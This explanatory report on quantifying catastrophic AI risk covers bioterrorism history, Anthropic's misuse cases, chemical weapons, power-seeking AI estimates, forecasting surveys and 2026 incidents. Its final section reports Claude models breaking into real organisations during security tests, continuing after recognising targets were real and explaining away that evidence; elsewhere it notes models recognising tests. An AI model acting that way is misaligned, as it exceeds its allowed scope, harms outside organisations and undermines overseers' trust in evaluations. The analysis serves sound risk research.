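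In 2008, an official US commission considered a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction more likely than not by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively", according to Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*. That condition makes the forecast almost impossible to score, because if no attack follows, its defenders can say that the world acted decisively enough.

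### What happens to the numbers afterwards

Lugar wrote that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who used it ignored the warning. In an appendix to the review, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list 119 documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023. Only 14 criticised its methods or results, and another 15 expressed doubts but used the numbers anyway. One headline reported the 70% figure for all four kinds of attack as a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. A blog post reported estimated probabilities of 30% to 40% as an *increase* of 30% to 40%. A cost-benefit analysis of technology against nuclear terrorism noted that its sources for the probability might have fatal shortcomings, but still relied on the survey on the grounds that a little information was better than none.

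The 0.3% and 1.5% figures could also easily be quoted without their conditions, which are harder to repeat than the numbers. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range and for their reasoning as well as a single number. With AI, the reasoning would show whether someone who says 1% and someone who says 0.005% disagree about laboratory accidents, the number of people who would attempt an attack, or how much a chatbot helps attackers. Researchers can look for evidence on each of these separately, without waiting for an epidemic.

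## What do past attacks and known cases of misuse prove?

Terrorists and criminals have occasionally used biological weapons, and have killed very few people with them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one caused any deaths, the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001, which made 22 people ill and killed five. Governments can use this history as a very rough starting point for estimating the risk without AI. In September 2026 Anthropic added a different kind of evidence, an account of scientists who had used its models for research that might help a weapons programme.

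### How rare biological attacks have been

The number of attacks depends on what researchers count. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, while *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* lists 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020. Some lists include hoaxes and threats. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) reviewed more than 270 alleged cases from the 20th century. He attributed 54 to terrorists and could substantiate only 27 of those. He found plenty of evidence that some people had wanted to kill on a large scale, but they had lacked the ability.

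The lists also miss some attacks. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning by contaminating salad bars, and no official account described it as a deliberate attack until 1997. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to overlook, although doctors might still mistake it for a natural outbreak.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed

Historians have learned most from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly sprayed what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the authorities didn't realise any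 attacks had taken place.

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on insiders' accounts. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous organism and would have struggled to produce and spread one if it had. The head of the programme had studied viruses at PhD level but lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria, so the case gives some support to the view that practical skill is the main barrier.

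Aum's failure doesn't show that the barrier will hold. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and he warns that later groups may be more competent. The case also can't show how much good advice would have helped. Suppose a project has four obstacles and a 20% chance of getting past each. It succeeds about once in 600 attempts. If AI raises the chance to 80% at one obstacle, the project still succeeds less than 1% of the time, but if AI does the same at all four, it succeeds 41% of the time. Aum's failure is consistent with AI making little difference or a very large one, depending on how many of the cult's problems better advice would have solved.

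The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters, which killed five people, came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years, though he died before a trial could test that conclusion. The sender therefore probably had far more skill and access than the rich group that harmed nobody, which had little relevant skill. Two cases can't establish a rule, but neither suggests that chatbots would quickly make novices capable of mass killing.

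### What 50 quiet years can rule out

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a "mass casualty event" with these weapons within five or ten years. No such biological attack followed, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist has started a deadly epidemic in the past 50 years. That doesn't show that the risk is tiny, because 50 years is a short time in which to look for something rare.

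If the annual rate is constant and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing no event in 50 years is e^(−50 × rate). That chance falls to 5% when the rate reaches about 6% a year. Statisticians turn this into a rule of thumb for anything that has not happened yet:

95% upper bound on the annual rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without an event

After 50 years without an event, the upper bound on the annual rate is 3/50, or 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 years without an event, and ruling out 0.15%, Righetti's estimate for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, would take about 2,000.

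| Annual rate | Chance of no event in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

The quiet half-century is therefore good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but it does little to distinguish a 0.15% risk from a 1% one. The chance of 50 quiet years is 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about 1.5 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 350 quiet years.

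Statisticians also have formulas that give a best estimate of the chance of an event that has not yet happened. After 50 years without such an event, one of the oldest, Laplace's rule of succession, gives about 2% a year, and a common alternative gives about 1%. The estimates differ only because the formulas make different assumptions, so a forecaster who says that history implies a 2% chance is mostly reporting a choice of method.

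Counting small attacks doesn't lower the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes. There were 42 incidents in 43 years, or about one a year, and none killed even ten people. The same rule of thumb puts the share of incidents that could turn into a catastrophe at no more than 3/42, or about 7%. At one incident a year, the catastrophe rate could be as high as 7% a year, about the same as the bound from counting years. Assuming that death tolls follow a particular mathematical pattern, and extending it from small attacks to enormous ones, could give a lower figure, but the result would depend on whether the pattern holds far beyond any attack on record.

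The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because biologists can do far more today than in 1976. Nearly all of the 50 years came before capable chatbots, so at best the record describes the baseline risk without them. If AI had doubled an annual risk of 0.15% in 2023, the chance of seeing no attack since then would have fallen only from about 99.5% to 99%. Risk modellers use the record as a starting point and rely on other evidence for the effect of AI.

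### Five cases from Anthropic

Forecasters disagree partly about how many people would attempt an attack. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which historians can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

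| Research | What Claude did | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Later edited some of the project's research documents | Blocked requests for help with a grant application |
| How a bird virus adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, because the project focused on weakening the virus |
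| A catalogue of animal venoms, meant for painkillers and other drugs | Helped build the catalogue and software to improve the molecules | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic's filters stopped only the requests about the mosquito-borne virus, and Claude did a good deal of work on the other projects before the company banned the accounts. Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, so it expected them to let research on new venoms and toxins through. Some of the coverage wrongly described all this misuse as "blocked". Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, for example, wrote that the company had blocked five concerning chats.

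Anthropic says it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. It was worried by the combination of the subject, the connections to state institutions and the scientists' efforts to hide. All of them had got round its ban on users in their region. The project on the mosquito-borne virus was due to take place at a military research institute, and the scientist redesigning toxins told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company didn't know whether the virus research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

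Independent experts disagreed about what the cases showed. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He pointed out that the pathogens already threaten public health and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge, he would want to know what the scientists had published, who funded them, and whether there was other evidence that their country had a weapons programme. The secrecy might point to such a programme, or it might mean that ambitious scientists wanted the best tools and their country was barred from using them.

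Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better. Weber goes further than Anthropic, which says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic does argue that innocent-looking requests prove little, since skilled weapons developers would disguise their work. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Anthropic's warning is fair, but such requests don't prove that someone is developing weapons either. If weapons developers and ordinary scientists send the same requests, we can't tell from a request which of them sent it.

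The same publication describes a case with clearer evidence. Anthropic found a group in Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. None of the five biological cases includes anything comparable.

The cases show that scientists with state backing want to use American models for sensitive research, and that bans don't keep them out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the mosquito-borne virus, the operator of the service that had given the researchers access returned within days. The cases are much weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic judged that Claude's help with the bird virus was mainly clerical, and nobody knows how the scientists would have done without it. They also had training, colleagues and, in some cases, specialised laboratories. Righetti's estimate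 covers epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, so these five cases give little reason to raise or lower it.

### Why a count of blocked chats is not a rate of attacks

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they don't show what is typical. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company doesn't say how many of the rest were worrying. Because the count covers research projects, multiplying it by 12 to get an annual figure of 420 wouldn't give an estimate of attempted attacks.

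Even a complete count of blocked requests would mostly consist of harmless requests blocked by mistake. Suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model in a year, and 10 of those are with would-be attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers' conversations and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everyone else's will block about 10,009, of which 9 come from attackers. If the number of attackers' conversations doubles to 20, the total rises only to about 10,018, a far smaller change than a slightly stricter filter would cause.

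The count can also fall while the danger grows. The service used by the virus researchers began sending other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's filters would then have had less to block, although the research continued. Better detection raises the count even if people behave as before.

Estimating how many people try to misuse AI would require a random sample of conversations, reviewers from outside the company, comparable figures from other developers and, most importantly, a way to identify suspicious users, which usually only governments can do. Companies currently decide for themselves what to publish. In a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University credited Anthropic for its disclosure but warned that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such dangers. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic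 says it blocked misuse of its AI*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released the report. A company in that position benefits from looking vigilant, although Anthropic also revealed how easily people had got past its controls.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical attacks are more common than biological ones, so history is a better guide to how often they happen. *A Descriptive Analysis* counts 434 events with chemical agents from 1990 to 2020, about three and a half times the biological total. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition and counts 353 incidents of chemical terrorism in 52 years. The annual number reached 32 in 2016 and fell to between 3 and 5 by 2020–2021. The paper's data end before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so they can't show whether AI has had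 any effect.

Aum Shinrikyo did kill people once it turned to chemistry. Its nerve agent attacks killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto in 1994, and killed 13 and injured more than 5,500 in the Tokyo underground in 1995, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research on the cult, explained the contrast with its biological work at the launch of his report. He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, the need for tacit knowledge is less of a barrier in chemistry, and a model that gives good written advice might make more difference there. But he was talking about trained people, and novices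 might do much worse.

The Tokyo attack killed 13 people, a tiny fraction of the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. If AI led to one attack that deadly every year, it would cause 13 deaths a year. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 1 million people amounts to 1,500 expected deaths a year, more than 100 times as many. Chemical weapons can kill far more people than they did in Tokyo, but governments have carried out the worst attacks. Iraq's air force killed as many as 5,000 people in the town of Halabja in 1988. Specialists also seem to consider pandemics the greater danger. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, whose main worry was biology that could cause a pandemic, not chemical attacks.

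There is also much less evidence about whether AI helps people build chemical weapons than biological ones. No trial of novices in a chemistry laboratory, comparable to Active Site's in biology, appears to have been published. Anthropic uses a single threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so a conclusion about biology could easily be used in place of one about chemistry. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the company that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross that threshold, but criticises the decision for depending so heavily on the judgement of a few experts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, has asked a group of scientific advisers to study AI. Their advice can identify dangers, but it can't replace an experiment that compares people with and without AI.

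Some of the existing evidence concerns whether a model will help rather than how useful its help would be. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models operating a computer sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. That is a failure of the models' safety training, but the tests did not address whether the support would have brought anyone closer to a weapon.

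The best-known study of AI and chemical weapons is *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues. Urbina worked at a small American drug company whose software designs potential medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for predicted toxicity, including some known nerve agents and many new molecules predicted to be even more poisonous.

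The experiment showed that people with the right expertise could turn a tool for designing medicines to a harmful purpose quickly and cheaply. The results included known nerve agents, which suggests that at least some of the predictions were sound. But the researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones are as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could produce. The study also had no comparison group, and specialists ran the software, so it didn't measure uplift for novices. A list of new poisons would add little to what a group like Aum could do, because chemists have known how to make nerve agents since the 1930s, and the one the cult used in Tokyo was among the earliest.

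## Can loss of control be given a number?

Estimates of the risk from biological or chemical weapons can start from past attacks, past epidemics and experiments with novices. Estimates of the risk of losing control of AI have no such starting point, because it has never happened on a catastrophic scale. The numbers researchers have published vary widely. When the foundation Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen reviewers to assess one well-known estimate, the reviewers' own estimates ranged from well below 0.001% to more than 75%.

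### Why misuse is easier to estimate

Fifty years without a deadly terrorist epidemic rule out an annual risk above about 6%. The equivalent record for AI is only two years long if one starts counting at the end of 2024, when companies were beginning to sell AI agents that could act by themselves. At the usual 95% level, two years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above 78%, because a 78% risk would still leave a 5% chance (0.22 × 0.22) of no catastrophe in either year. Even this weak limit applies only to the models of those two years, and most of the worry is about later models.

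When there is no record of an event, forecasters can sometimes estimate its risk from the record of similar events, but they disagree about what advanced AI is similar to. If it belongs with 1,000 earlier inventions, none of which caused humans to lose control of their future, the rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of cases puts the risk below 0.3%. Someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among other large animals, many of which then died out, will get a far higher figure. No data can show which comparison is right.

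Researchers can also experiment on the models that an attacker might use. Active Site gave novices 2025 models and counted how many finished the tasks. But most loss-of-control scenarios involve systems much more capable than today's, so an estimate has to include a forecast of what companies will build, how they will train it and which safeguards they will have by then.

An existing model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the models the company had in July, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves properly in 10,000 tests, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but only in situations like those in the tests. If the model can tell tests from real use, the result may be very little evidence of how it behaves in real use.

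The size of the harm is just as uncertain. Suppose that 99 out of 100 losses of control would kill 1,000 people each, and the other would kill all 8 billion. The average is about 80 million deaths, almost all from the worst case. If the worst case instead happens once in 10,000 losses of control, the average falls to about 800,000. An estimate of expected harm therefore depends mostly on the worst case, which is the outcome researchers know least about.

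Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because engineers learned from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because some AI accidents might be irreversible and a capable model might hide what it can do.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, made the estimate that the foundation's reviewers assessed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how having power would help them. He split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

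| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
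| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen above 10%. A reader who thinks later progress has made the first two steps certain, but keeps his other figures, would get about 10% (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95).

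The total is sensitive to small changes. Raising the probability of every step by 10 percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, and lowering every step by 10 points gives 1.6%. The totals differ eightfold, yet few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for a claim about technology decades away.

Splitting a claim into steps can also make the overall probability too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chances at the next three should be well above 50%. People find it hard to fully imagine that the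 earlier steps have happened, so they may forget to raise the later probabilities. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain covers AI systems that seek power, but not, for example, a gradual loss of human influence in which no system seeks power.

The product can also be too high, because someone who thinks a step is very unlikely may hesitate to write anything below 10%. If the right figure is 1%, the product is ten times too high, and the same error at two steps makes it a hundred times too high. So Carlsmith's use of six steps is not enough to show that the true figure is higher than his. The chain is more useful for finding disagreements. If one reader gives the third step 10% and another gives it 90%, they know they should be discussing how hard it is to train a system to behave as intended.

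### Experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent months writing forecasts, discussing them in teams and trying to change each other's minds. Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). These are the median estimates for AI by 2100:

| | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
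|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists considered extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. The specialists may have chosen to study AI risk because they already found it alarming, which would push their estimates up. But the superforecasters had been worse than the specialists at predicting AI progress.

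A follow-up study suggests that the superforecasters' estimates were low not only because they expected slow progress. If that had been the only reason, recent events should have raised the estimates. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that very powerful AI would exist by 2100. Yet the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group's estimate changed much over eight weeks of working together.

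Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would narrow the gap between the two groups. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the disagreement was about how societies and AI systems would behave over many decades, so events in the next few years would do little to change either side's view.

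Larger surveys don't settle the question either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, the wording is the most likely explanation for the higher median.

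The 2026 survey that Axios reported is even harder to compare with these figures, because a catastrophe as the survey defines it could result from someone misusing a model, without any loss of control.

### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

Engineers have calculated the risk of accidents that had never happened. For the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen diagrammed the ways a reactor could fail, estimated how often each pump, valve and operator would go wrong, and combined the results. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, doesn't require past meltdowns because it calculates their probability from records of smaller failures.

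*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a procedure for applying this method to AI. Assessors go systematically through an AI system's abilities and the ways it could affect the world, trace possible paths from these to harm, and assign each path to bands of likelihood and severity. This makes hazards harder to overlook and forces assessors to write down their reasoning, but it can't supply the failure rates. A valve manufacturer can test thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable data on how often an AI system will deceive its operators in a situation it hasn't encountered before.

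The calculation can also go wrong when failures are connected. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100 and fail independently, both will miss about one in 10,000, but if they share a blind spot, both may miss one in 100. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators meant to back each other up. Chin draws on a theory of accidents in complex systems to argue that small failures can interact to cause a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended. An AI system used to check another built in a similar way could easily share its blind spots.

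A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margins of error in its estimates of reactor risk. The method stayed in use because engineers kept correcting it with operating data from hundreds of reactors. AI developers replace their models every few months, so data on one model may be out of date before there is enough to correct an estimate.

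A probability is also of limited use without an agreed level of acceptable risk. Designers of large passenger aircraft, for example, must show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practice in high-risk industries, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

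### Putting a price on imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from that last problem. Economists usually speak of uncertainty when people know what might happen but not how likely it is. The paper argues that with AI, people can't even list what might happen. A regulator assessing a new medicine knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the medicine causes it. AI regulators have no comparable list of harms, and they tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones.

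Carpenter and colleagues propose having two groups work separately. One writes detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats. The idea comes partly from the US terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radiological bomb in Atlanta.

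Their mathematical model begins with a standard formula from insurance:

Total loss over a period = the sum of the losses from each event in that period

Both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. In the simplest version, the average annual total is each possible event's probability multiplied by its loss, summed over all events. Suppose the writers produce three separate scenarios, and the underwriters give them annual probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, with losses of $50 billion, $1 trillion and $20 trillion. The expected annual losses are $50 million, $100 million and $200 million, for a total of $350 million. An analyst who counted only catastrophes that had already happened would estimate the total at zero.

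The model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the last group into the second, so the estimate covers more of what could go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this gives better estimates than relying on history alone. They also expect scenario writing to reduce exaggerated fears, because an implausible story becomes harder to believe when its author has to explain every step.

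There is evidence that detail can have the opposite effect. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second event is a special case of the first, but the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. Underwriters who read a vivid story about an AI catastrophe could make the same mistake. Keeping the underwriters apart from the writers helps if the writers would otherwise defend their stories, but it doesn't make the stories less vivid.

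The comparison with terrorism insurance is also limited, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was. They estimated only their losses if it went off, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they covered. For loss of control, the main dispute is over the probability, and underwriters have no claims data on it. The method would produce a more complete list of dangers and a record of why people gave each one the number they did, but it has no independent source for the numbers.

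### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of arriving at a probability. Insurers use past frequencies, but no set of past events is close enough to an AI catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a large asteroid strike partly from physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard in this case as a guess that looks more rigorous than it is because it is expressed as a number.

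They also doubt that a good forecasting record shows someone can estimate rare risks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 separate events whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Almost certainly none will happen, and ordinary scoring methods will barely penalise the forecaster for being wrong by a factor of 100. A person can therefore score very well on everyday questions while greatly exaggerating rare risks. The tournament's results are consistent with this worry, since accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

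Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a democratic government that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they can examine. It can't provide one if its case rests on some forecasters' intuitions. They still support government action, but favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

Defenders of such estimates reply that people constantly have to make decisions about unique events. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that words like "unlikely" hide disagreements that numbers reveal, and that some forecasters are demonstrably good at predicting one-off political events. This is a sound reply to anyone who rejects all such probabilities, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection about rare catastrophes, which nobody has a track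 record of predicting.

Posner argues that refusing to spend money on a danger also implies a probability, and this point is harder to avoid. How much it matters depends on the cost of the policy. Suppose a government values only the lives of the 340 million people in the United States, at $13 million each, and spreads the tournament's probabilities of extinction evenly over the 78 years to 2100. The expected loss is then about $215 billion a year using the superforecasters' probability and $1.7 trillion a year using the specialists'.

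| Annual cost of the rule | Share of the risk it must remove: superforecasters | Share of the risk it must remove: AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| $100 billion | 47% | 6% |
| $1 trillion | Cannot break even | 59% |

The eightfold disagreement makes little difference for an inexpensive rule, such as one that requires companies to report incidents. The main question there is whether the rule removes even a small part of the risk. But for a ban that costs $1 trillion a year, the disagreement determines whether the ban is worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against the most expensive policies. It also applies to the first row if the superforecasters' 0.38% could just as well have been 0.0001%, and nothing in the tournament excludes that possibility.

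### What the incidents of 2026 measure

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access.

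The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model broke into one company and stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

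These are real events, so it is tempting to calculate a rate from them. The answer depends almost entirely on what one divides by:

| Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 481 million records of many kinds that Anthropic searched | 1 in 69 million |
| 6 | 141,006 security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9 | 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute | 1 in 5 |

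The last row comes from a separate incident with Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model took actions outside the limits of the test that affected real people and organisations. The rate in this row is about 14 million times the rate in the first. Most of the 481 million records gave a model no opportunity to attack anything, so the first rate is almost useless for judging how models behave when they have the opportunity. The last rate describes one model in one unusual test, without the safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's products.

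Counting incidents also requires classifying them. In July Anthropic considered its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup, not the models' conduct. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that the company had given Congress the first interpretation in a letter and later had to retreat from it. A list of alignment failures drawn up in July would have left these cases out, although the events were the same in both accounts.

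Anthropic's follow-up experiments are more informative than the count. The researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, although it stopped when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were hints that the attack was unauthorised. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it kept going in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are more useful than a rate per million records because they apply to a particular situation. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows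 what they would do in the real world.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised its clients that two companies' disclosures in nine days established that the risk was "no longer hypothetical", though not that there was a pattern across the industry. That is correct for the risk that a model breaks into somebody's computers, but catastrophic loss of control requires much more. In Anthropic's four cases, a single copy of the model was working on its assigned task, and the company found no sign that it coordinated with other copies, had goals beyond the task or tried to hide. Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control are capability, a harmful propensity and opportunity. The incidents are good evidence that models have a propensity to take reckless actions and that companies give them opportunities by accident, but they don't show that the models had the capability to keep control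 from people who wanted it back.

To get from such incidents to a catastrophe, one would need something like this:

Expected catastrophes per year = relevant runs per year × chance of a harmful action in each run × chance that nobody stops it × chance that it then grows into a catastrophe

Suppose there are 1 million relevant runs a year, a harmful action occurs in 1 out of 20,000, and people fail to stop half of them. That leaves 25 harmful actions a year. If 1 in 1,000 of these would grow into a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 2.5%. If the figure is 1 in 10 million, the risk is 1 in 400,000. The incidents provide some evidence about the earlier terms but almost none about the last, the share that would grow into a catastrophe. None of Anthropic's four did, but with only four cases, a true share as high as 53% can't be ruled out at the usual 5% significance level.

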